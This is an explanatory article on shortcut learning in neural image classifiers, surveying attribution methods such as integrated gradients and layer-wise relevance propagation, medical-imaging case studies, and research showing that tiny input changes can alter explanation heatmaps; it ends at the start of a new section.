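# Shortcut learning in neural networks and the fragility of the explanations used to detect it

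## What a shortcut is and what an attribution map shows

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. To teach one to classify images, developers feed it labelled pictures, and a training procedure changes the numbers until the network's answers mostly match the labels. Developers don't write the rule that the network ends up applying, and it often depends on something that merely accompanies the right answer in the training pictures, such as the field behind a cow. The rule then fails on pictures where the field is missing. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Attribution methods became a common way to look for it. They score every pixel or word of an input for its part in one prediction. For images, the scores form a heatmap, or saliency map, that a person can inspect.

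In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always sat in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to random guessing on pictures that broke it. It had learned to use the object's position and had learned nothing useful about its shape. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, could not have taken this shortcut.

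Geirhos and colleagues place the location rule within four sets of decision rules, each contained in the one before:

1. All possible rules, most of them useless. "Answer star if there is a white pixel" belongs here, since both shapes contain white pixels.
2. Training solutions, which give the right answers on the training pictures. Some of them fail on any fresh picture, which is ordinary overfitting.
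3. I.i.d. test solutions, which also succeed on new data from the same distribution as the training data (i.i.d. stands for "independent and identically distributed"). Developers usually get such a test set by splitting one collection at random. Shape and location both work here, and so does counting white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars.
4. The intended solution, which keeps working on data that differ systematically from the training data. For stars and moons, most people would say this is shape.

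A shortcut is a rule that is in the third set but not the fourth. An i.i.d. test cannot identify it, because the shape, location and pixel-counting rules all give the same answers on pictures from the training distribution. A bigger test set of the same kind does not help. Telling the rules apart requires an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, which uses data where they disagree. Randomising the size of the objects makes pixel counting fail, and moving them around makes the location rule fail.

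Each such test exposes only the shortcuts its designers thought to break. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a good out-of-distribution test should have a clear shift in the data and a well-defined right answer, and that most current models should struggle with it. Testing a network on white noise after training it on photographs shifts the data, but no answer is correct. Choosing tests that most models struggle with saves effort, but failure rates on those tests are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use.

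### Spurious features, core features and reliance

In the field's stock example, recognition systems correctly handled cows on alpine pasture but missed or misclassified cows on a beach (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018, *Recognition in Terra Incognita*). The cow's appearance is the core feature, which determines the label under the intended task. The grass is a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) observe in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that the literature uses "spurious" and "shortcut" largely interchangeably. The terms are still worth distinguishing, because a dataset can contain a spurious feature that a given model does not use as a shortcut.

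Which features are spurious depends on the task the model is meant to do. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with a classifier that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The background is spurious if the task is to judge the bird by its characteristics, but if the task is to classify the same pictures by habitat, the background is relevant and the bird's characteristics are spurious. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those created by data collection. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so that correlation would remain in a more representative collection. If a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures, that correlation is an accident of sampling, and a more representative collection would remove it.

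A feature can be highly predictive and still unwanted. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label, but *Navigating Shortcuts* objects that a spurious correlation can be perfect. The objection seems right, since a hospital's mark on an X-ray can predict pneumonia very well if that hospital sees more pneumonia cases than others. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give a harmless example in which the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Brightness therefore predicts tides fairly well, although neither causes the other.

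Bell and Wang also reviewed 287 machine-learning papers to see what researchers mean when they call a correlation spurious. Only 4% used a causal definition, which is the standard one in statistics. The most common reason, given in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation would not generalise to new data; 36% called it irrelevant to the task, 28% harmful, and 18% unlike what a human would use. Some papers used more than one of these standards, and the standards can disagree. If a diagnostic model relies on a real sign of disease that no doctor has noticed, the correlation is spurious only by the standard of what a human would use.

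*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reports that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut. It lists three in use: a feature that works on i.i.d. data but fails under a shift, a feature with a non-causal link to the label, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes can disrupt. The paper proposes comparing two features using pairs of inputs. Suppose a model must sort handwritten digits into low and high, and the digits are also red or green. The model makes one kind of error when it gives different labels to two digits of the same class because their colours differ, and another when it gives the same label to two digits of different classes because their colours match. The average of the two error rates is the model's shortcut bias towards colour, which is 1 if the model relies only on colour and 0 if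 it relies only on the digit.

Li and colleagues then prove that if a core feature exists, any model with accuracy strictly between zero and one has some shortcut feature relative to it. This makes the term very broad, since it also covers ordinary mistakes. The definition seems more useful for measuring a suspected shortcut than for deciding whether a model has one.

Reliance is how much a model's output changes when someone removes or alters a feature. A network can encode the grass without relying on it, meaning that its internal activations carry information about the grass but its answer doesn't use it. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, measured reliance by adding noise to parts of images and recording the loss of accuracy. For the class "drake" in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, noise on any of the spurious regions reduced a standard network's accuracy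 by more than 40%, while noise on any of the core regions reduced it by less than 5%. Some of the loss may come from the noise itself, because noisy images are unlike the training images. But that doesn't easily explain the difference between the regions, since the core regions got noise too.

Some reliance on a shortcut feature may even be statistically correct. Hermann and colleagues built artificial datasets in which the core and shortcut features are correlated, so the best possible classifier uses both. They therefore measure bias as the trained model's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the optimal classifier. This correction assumes that future data will resemble the training data, and relying on a shortcut is dangerous when they don't.

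### Worst-group accuracy

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 pictures of cows and camels:

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 475 | 25 |
| Camels | 25 | 475 |

The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" gets 950 of them right, an average accuracy of 95%. It gets every cow on sand wrong, and every camel on grass. Worst-group accuracy makes this visible. It divides the data into groups, one for each combination of label $y$ and spurious feature $a$, and reports the accuracy of the model $f$ in the group where it does worst:

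$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{(y,a)} \Pr\big(f(x)=y \mid y, a\big)$$

The grass rule's worst-group accuracy is 0%. A rule that classifies by the animal and errs one time in ten in every group has 90% accuracy both on average and in its worst group. Anyone choosing between the two by average accuracy would pick the grass rule.

Real networks tend to rely partly on the shortcut and partly on the intended feature. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto water and land backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network with ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group, the combination of bird type and background it classified least accurately. A rule that used only the background would have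 scored zero on that group, so the network was evidently using the bird as well, though not enough.

The measure is limited because someone has to name the spurious feature in advance and label the test data for it. If nobody thinks of the photographer's signature, the test data won't be grouped by it.

### What an attribution method computes

Attribution methods can be used without such a list of suspected shortcuts. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider a network that computes a function $F$ from an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ to a number, such as the score for "cow". They define an attribution as a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the output relative to a baseline input $x'$ that represents the absence of signal. For images, the baseline is often a black picture.

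The oldest of the methods in common use is the simple gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

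$$M_i(x) = \left| \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

For a colour image, the map uses the largest value across each pixel's colour channels. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. If a pixel is bright, a very small change to it would change the score a lot.

The gradient measures sensitivity at one point, which can differ completely from reliance. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-variable network whose output equals $x$ between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, but changing $x$ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0, so the network relies on $x$ entirely. The same can happen with the cow picture. If it has so much grass that a little more or less makes no difference, the gradient on the grass is close to zero, and the grass appears dark on the map even though it decides the answer.

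Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as the remedy, adds up the gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the black picture brightens gradually into the photograph, and the method collects the gradient at each stage. In practice 20 to 300 gradient computations suffice. For the one-variable network with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second; half of the distance 2 is 1, the full change in the output. This holds generally, a property they call completeness:

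$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through the function $x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients gives each variable a half. With the baseline $(1,0)$, it gives $x_2$ the full 1 and $x_1$ zero. Both answers are correct, because each compares the input with a different baseline. In images, a pixel that equals the baseline gets a score of exactly zero because the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero. With a black baseline, the black pixels in a crow's plumage therefore always score zero, even if the model relies on them.

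DeepLIFT, the method from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), also compares the input with a reference. It runs both through the network, takes the difference in activation at every neuron, and passes these differences back from the output to the input by fixed rules. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) explains that the scores again sum to the change in output, and that the method is less affected where gradients flatten out. However, Sundararajan and colleagues point out that it can produce different scores for two networks that compute exactly the same function.

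Grad-CAM produces a coarser attribution map. It takes the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, usually the last, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds them up, and sets negative values to zero. The result is a smooth blob over a region of the image, which is easy to read but can't separate neighbouring details.

LIME treats the network as a black box. It switches parts of the input on and off many times, records the network's outputs, and fits a linear model to them. The coefficients of that model are the scores. These scores are valid only near the original input, and they depend on how the user generates the altered inputs.

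Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added to the input, taken over every possible order of adding the features. An exact calculation needs an evaluation for every subset of features, which is impractical beyond about twenty features, so methods such as KernelSHAP estimate the values from a sample of subsets. Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree even in simple cases. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, concede that preferring one result "seems somewhat subjective".

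If any of these methods gives high scores to the grass in a picture of a cow, that is some evidence that the grass raised the network's score for "cow" relative to the method's baseline. The person who set the task has to decide whether the grass should count. The map doesn't show which property of the region mattered, such as its colour or texture, and sometimes it doesn't show which object mattered. Singla and Feizi give an example in which a single neuron's heatmap covers both a cougar and some wires. By altering the image to increase the neuron's activation, they found that the neuron responded to the wires.

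## Heatmaps expose wrong cues in image classifiers, 2016 to 2021

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, included an early test of whether attribution could expose a deliberately planted shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

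The participants were graduate students who had taken at least one machine-learning course. Each saw ten of the classifier's predictions, including two errors, on a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. They said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same pictures.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
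|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The classifier's designers had built it to use snow, so the explanations weren't needed to establish that it did. The study measured whether people could identify the shortcut from an explanation, and nearly all of them could. But no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, and nobody saw explanations of a sound classifier. Some of the loss of trust could therefore have come from general suspicion.

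Another experiment in the paper partly addresses this gap. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to sort newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, but for one they first removed many words from the training text that would not generalise. The classifier trained on the uncleaned text was more accurate on newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on websites about the same subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). Crowd workers who compared explanations from both were good at picking the one that generalised better, so the explanations did not simply make them distrust every classifier.

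### Clever Hans and the clustering of heatmaps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, described a shortcut that nobody had planted. PASCAL VOC 2007 is a benchmark of 9,963 photographs, and about a fifth of its horse pictures carry a source tag near the bottom edge because they come from the same online image collection. The researchers used the benchmark to compare a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises local patterns in several areas of a picture and feeds the summaries to a linear model. Average precision on horses was almost the same, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model.

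The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the model's output score and passes it back towards the pixels. If neuron $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, it receives the same share of $j$'s relevance:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

The pixel scores add up to the model's output. The heatmap for the neural network was brightest on the horse and rider, while the heatmap for the Fisher vector model was brightest on the corner with the tag.

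Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of a horse picture. The Fisher vector model no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified the picture as a horse. The heatmap had identified a suspicious region, and the edits showed that adding or removing the tag could change the model's classification. Edits to a few pictures can't show how common the problem is, but across the test set the Fisher vector model also recognised a much larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones.

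Machine-learning researchers use the name "Clever Hans" for models that get right answers from unintended cues. The name comes from a horse that seemed to understand human language and do arithmetic. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts that Hans relied on the facial expressions of the people asking the questions, and couldn't answer when he couldn't see their faces. Hiding their faces was the same kind of test as cutting out the tag, because both removed the suspected cue.

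Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, to sort them:

1. LRP produces a heatmap for every picture of one class.
2. The program shrinks each heatmap to a grid of the same size, 20 by 20 in the main experiments, by adding up the relevance in each cell.
3. It links each heatmap to the few that resemble it most. The entry $w_{ij}$ of a matrix $W$ is 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 otherwise.
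4. It counts the groups in this network of links. With $D$ the diagonal matrix that holds each heatmap's number of links, it forms the matrix $L = D - W$ and computes its eigenvalues. If the heatmaps fall into four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the program looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.
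5. A clustering algorithm assigns the heatmaps to groups, and a person looks at each group to judge whether the strategy behind it is sound.

The reason for the zeros is that, for any list of numbers $x$ with one number per heatmap,

$$x^\top L x = \sum_{\text{linked pairs}} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

This is zero only when all linked heatmaps have the same number. Each separate group can have its own number, so each adds one independent solution.

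For the Fisher vector model's horses, SpRAy found four groups: horses with riders, tags in portrait pictures, tags in landscape pictures, and hurdles with other show-jumping scenery. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate the tagged pictures in this way. But manual inspection had already found the tag, so this result shows that SpRAy could recover a known shortcut.

SpRAy's result for aeroplanes was new. The neural network needed square inputs, so the researchers had filled out the photographs by repeating their border pixels. Around aeroplanes this usually made smooth strips of blue, and the network had learned to use them. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. This is better evidence than the snow or tag examples that attribution can lead to an unsuspected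 cue. But SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, which suits cues that stay in one place, such as borders and corners. It would probably be worse at grouping heatmaps when the cue moves around the picture.

### A pneumonia model that could use the hospital

Medical images contain similar cues because hospitals differ in their equipment and in how ill their patients are. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but in only about 1% of the others.

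They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone. The pooled score can be higher than both because many of the pooled comparisons are between a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and knowing the hospital is enough to rank that pair. A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861.

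A separate network could identify the hospital system from the image for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Its heatmaps were often bright over the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. These heatmaps show how a network can recognise a hospital, but they don't show that the pneumonia network did so. The token also wasn't necessary. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

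The evidence about the pneumonia network came from an experiment on its training data. Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying how the cases were split:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two systems | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
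| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks scored on the familiar systems, while their scores at Indiana were lower than with balanced data. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the gap between the two columns is large enough to make reliance on the hospital the most plausible explanation.

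Collecting data at one hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish without error between portable X-rays from the inpatient wards and those from the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one type stored its images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the images by hand.

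### COVID-19 detectors

During the pandemic, several groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a detector to find out what it had learned, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). In their first dataset, the positives came from a GitHub collection of 408 X-rays, many cropped from scientific papers, and the 112,120 negatives came from the NIH. Their second dataset had 97,866 images, with positives and negatives from different collections in the same region of Spain.

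DeGrave and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.992 when they trained and tested networks on the first dataset, and 0.76 when they tested the same networks on the second. When they trained on the second dataset and tested on the first, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70. The networks lost about half of their advantage over chance in the first case and about 60% in the second. Different definitions of a positive case did not fully explain the gap. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have normal-looking lungs, but the gap remained when the researchers counted only cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Using simpler models did not close the gap either.

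The external test showed that the detectors had learned cues that did not transfer, and the heatmaps suggested which cues these were. DeGrave and colleagues made the heatmaps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images instead of using a single baseline. The maps were sometimes bright over the lungs, but often also over left–right markers, image edges and shoulders.

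To test the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The estimated odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to roughly even. For the positive image they fell from about 22,000 to 1 to about 80 to 1, which is still a confident diagnosis. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker swap did, and only about four raised the negative image's score more. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the odds, though only to about 1 in 120. These edits show that both cues affected the output, but they are too few to establish how much of the detectors' overall accuracy came from these cues.

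An external test can also miss a shortcut if the new hospital's images contain the same one. In the Spanish dataset, 58% of the positive images and 5% of the negative ones were taken with the beam passing from front to back. A detector that relied on beam direction would pass a test at any hospital with a similar imbalance. Zech and colleagues similarly warned that a network trained to detect collapsed lungs might learn to spot the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment, and then miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

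### Medical imaging models since 2024

Developers now often build classifiers on a foundation model, a large network that has already learned general features from a broad collection of data. Any shortcut in those features can pass to every classifier built on them. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, trained a COVID-19 classifier on top of one such model, PubMedCLIP, with X-rays from the NIH and the same GitHub collection. Its balanced accuracy was 88.6%, but it gave a false alarm for 40% of the GitHub patients without COVID-19. Heatmaps showed that the foundation model treated pairs of positive X-rays as similar because both had text on them, which is the likely cause of the false alarms. The researchers also tested the cause directly for the general-purpose model CLIP by adding a logo to every picture in a truck-classification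 task, which cut accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%.

Snow, a source tag and printed text are easy to see and name once a heatmap highlights them. Later blind tests of attribution did not offer this advantage. Some medical shortcuts have no outline. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that sharpness and contrast could each separate COVID-19 cases from the rest in COVIDx, a public X-ray collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. It would be hard to tell from a bright patch on a heatmap that a classifier was relying on a difference in sharpness.

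Pathology, where models classify images of stained tissue, has the same difficulty because medical centres use different stains and scanners. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared ten foundation models by checking which images each model represented as most similar. Virchow2 was the only one in which cancer type mattered more than medical centre among an image's 50 nearest neighbours. Kömen and colleagues later tested 20 models on images from 34 centres. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that their robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and that correcting both the stains and the models' representations did not eliminate the losses in performance between centres.

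These scores show what the models encode but not what their diagnoses rely on, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cautions. *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* provides more direct evidence from networks that distinguish two types of lung cancer. When a centre contributed only one type to the training data, the networks made far fewer errors on that type at that centre and more errors on the other. They had evidently learned to associate the centre's images with the only label they had seen there. Models that answer medical questions about images can also exploit the text, and can sometimes answer correctly without the image.

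By late 2026 the encoding problem had become smaller. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that additional training raised the robustness score of every pathology model tested by 0.048 to 0.366, bringing most scores close to 0.9. The models' ability to separate tissue classes changed comparatively little. Larger models are a less promising remedy. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve pathology foundation models under eleven kinds of image change and found that mid-sized models were at least as robust as larger ones.

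## Small input changes that alter the explanation: Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017 to 2019

The studies of snow, source tags and hospital markers relied on heatmaps of unaltered pictures. In October 2017, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, three researchers at Stanford University, reported in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that changes too small for a person to see could alter a photograph's heatmap. The network still gave the same label, but the heatmap highlighted a different part of the picture. They presented a short version at a workshop that year and published the full paper in July 2019 at AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference.

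Their motivating example is from pathology, where a network classifies a tissue image as malignant and the map highlights one part of it. A doctor might examine that part closely or look for the same features in other patients. But if the map for an identical-looking image with the same diagnosis highlights a different part, the doctor has no good reason to follow either map.

Ghorbani and colleagues call an explanation fragile if two inputs that look the same to a person and get the same predicted label can have very different explanations. Researchers had known since 2013 that tiny changes to a picture, called adversarial perturbations, could make a network give the wrong label. A fragile explanation is harder to notice than a fragile prediction because the label doesn't change.

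To find the most damaging change to an image $x$, they pose an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \text{label}(x+\delta) = \text{label}(x)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, $I$ is the explanation, and $D$ measures how much two explanations differ. The expression $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on that change. Many of the reported results use $\epsilon = 8$ on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range.

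The second condition keeps only the label fixed, so the network's confidence can change a great deal. In one example from *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, an attack on the gradient map for a photograph of a llama raised confidence from 55.4% to 99.8%. An attack on the integrated-gradients map for a different photograph raised it from 71.1% to 94.8%.

### A function whose explanation flips

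A function of two numbers is enough to produce the effect. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, and move the input from $(1.01, 1.00)$ to $(1.00, 1.01)$. Each number changes by only 0.01, and the output is 1.01 both times. But the explanations change as follows:

| Method | At (1.01, 1.00) | At (1.00, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) |
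| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) |

At the first point, a small increase in $x_1$ raises the output and a small change in $x_2$ does nothing, so the gradient is $(1, 0)$. At the second point, the gradient is $(0, 1)$. Integrated gradients has the same problem. It attributes the whole output to $x_1$ at the first point, because $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$ all along the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1.01, 1.00)$. It attributes the whole output to $x_2$ at the second point, because $x_2$ is larger all along that path.

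The Shapley values hardly change. Adding $x_1$ first raises the output from 0 to 1.01, and adding it after $x_2$ raises it from 1.00 to 1.01, so its average contribution is 0.51. The flip therefore depends on the attribution method as well as on the function. In this case, Shapley values also show more accurately how much the function relies on each number, since setting either one to zero would lower the output by at most 0.01.

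A small input change could also mislead a search for shortcuts. Suppose a network's score for "cow" is the larger of two signals, one from the grass and one from the horns, and the two are almost equal. A change too small to see could switch the gradient map from highlighting the grass to highlighting the horns. A person would suspect a shortcut from the first map but think the classifier was sound from the second.

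Networks with ReLU units contain many switches of this kind. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For positive numbers, two such units compute the maximum exactly:

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network is a linear function of its input and its gradient stays constant. Sarpong and Commey describe the prediction as piecewise linear and the attribution as piecewise constant. When the input crosses from one piece to the next, the output changes continuously but the gradient jumps.

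### The iterative attack

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked three of the attribution methods introduced earlier: the simple gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. They first divide each pixel's score by the sum of all the scores. The normalised map, $R(x)$, records only relative importance, so an attack can't succeed by making every score larger or smaller in proportion. The attacker must have access to the network's weights, and proceeds as follows:

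1. Start from the original image $x_t$ and choose a quantity $D$ to increase.
2. Compute how $D$ would respond to a small change in each pixel. Move every pixel up or down by a fixed step $\alpha$, whichever increases $D$:
$$x^{p} = x^{p-1} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(x_t, x^{p-1})\big)$$
3. If any pixel is now more than $\epsilon$ away from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
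4. Repeat this 300 times. Among the images produced along the way, return the one with the largest $D$ that still has the original label.

With a step size of 0.5, a pixel that always moved in the same direction would reach the limit of 8 after 16 steps, which left the attack many more steps to revise the pattern of changes. The algorithm discards images with the wrong label at the end, but does nothing to prevent label changes during the steps.

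The attacker can choose among three objectives:

| Attack | Quantity to increase | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | $-\sum_{i \in B} R(x)_i$ | Lower the scores of $B$, the $k$ pixels that originally scored highest |
| Mass-centre | $\lVert C(x) - C(x_t) \rVert_2$ | Move the map's centre of mass, $C$, as far as possible |
| Targeted | $\sum_{i \in A} R(x)_i$ | Raise the scores in a region $A$ of the attacker's choice |

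The centre of mass is the average pixel position, weighted by the scores. Ghorbani and colleagues chose it because the centre of a heatmap often draws a viewer's attention. The targeted attack is the most worrying for anyone who uses heatmaps to audit a model, because it could draw attention to a harmless region and away from an important one.

The second step is difficult for ReLU networks. The attack uses the derivative of the map with respect to the image, but the map is itself made of gradients, which stay constant until a ReLU switches on or off. Between switches the derivative is zero, so it doesn't show how to change the image. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with softplus, $\ln(1 + e^z)$, when they compute the attack. The slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1, so every small change in the image has some effect on the map. They then test the resulting image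 on the original ReLU network.

The maximum function shows how this works. With softplus in place of both ReLUs, $x_1$ has 69% of the normalised importance at $(1.01, 1.00)$. Lowering $x_1$ or raising $x_2$ reduces that share, so one step of size 0.01 moves the input to $(1.00, 1.01)$. The share of $x_1$ falls only to 68% in the softplus version, but it falls from 100% to zero in the original function, because that function switches from returning $x_1$ to returning $x_2$.

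### Results on photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues ran their main experiment on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. They also trained their own network to 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures. For integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, they used an average image as the baseline instead of a black one. As a control, they shifted every pixel by $\epsilon$, randomly up or down.

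Ghorbani, Abid and Zou used two measures to compare the maps before and after the input was changed. Spearman's rank correlation compares how two maps rank all the pixels; it is 1 if the order is the same and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The top-1,000 intersection is the share of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels that remain in the top 1,000. Researchers have since disagreed about such measures, and *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) argues for measuring the angle between maps.

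Random changes alone altered the explanations considerably. At $\epsilon = 8$, fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for each of the three methods. The maps still overlapped more than unrelated maps would. An ImageNet picture typically has about 50,000 pixels at the size networks use, so two unrelated selections of 1,000 would share about 2%.

This measure depends on exact position, so if every bright spot moved by a pixel or two, the overlap could be very low even though a viewer would see much the same map. Ghorbani and colleagues observed that random changes did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps, though small patches of high scores appeared and disappeared. The result is a good reason to distrust claims about single pixels, but much weaker evidence against the claim that a map highlights a horse or a corner of the picture.

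The deliberate attacks moved whole regions. They lowered both measures far more than random changes did, and the maps changed significantly even at $\epsilon = 2$. The top-k and mass-centre attacks lowered the two measures by about the same amount, but the mass-centre attack moved the centre of mass further. Ghorbani and colleagues found that this displacement matched their visual impression of how much a map had changed better than the other measures did.

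Integrated gradients was the most resistant of the three methods to both random and deliberate changes, though its maps still changed substantially under attack. Its resistance is probably because it averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the image, and changing the image barely moves the part of the path near the baseline. Maps for CIFAR-10 images were more resistant than those for ImageNet images, which Ghorbani, Abid and Zou attribute to CIFAR-10 images having fewer pixels.

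### An attack on explanations by training example

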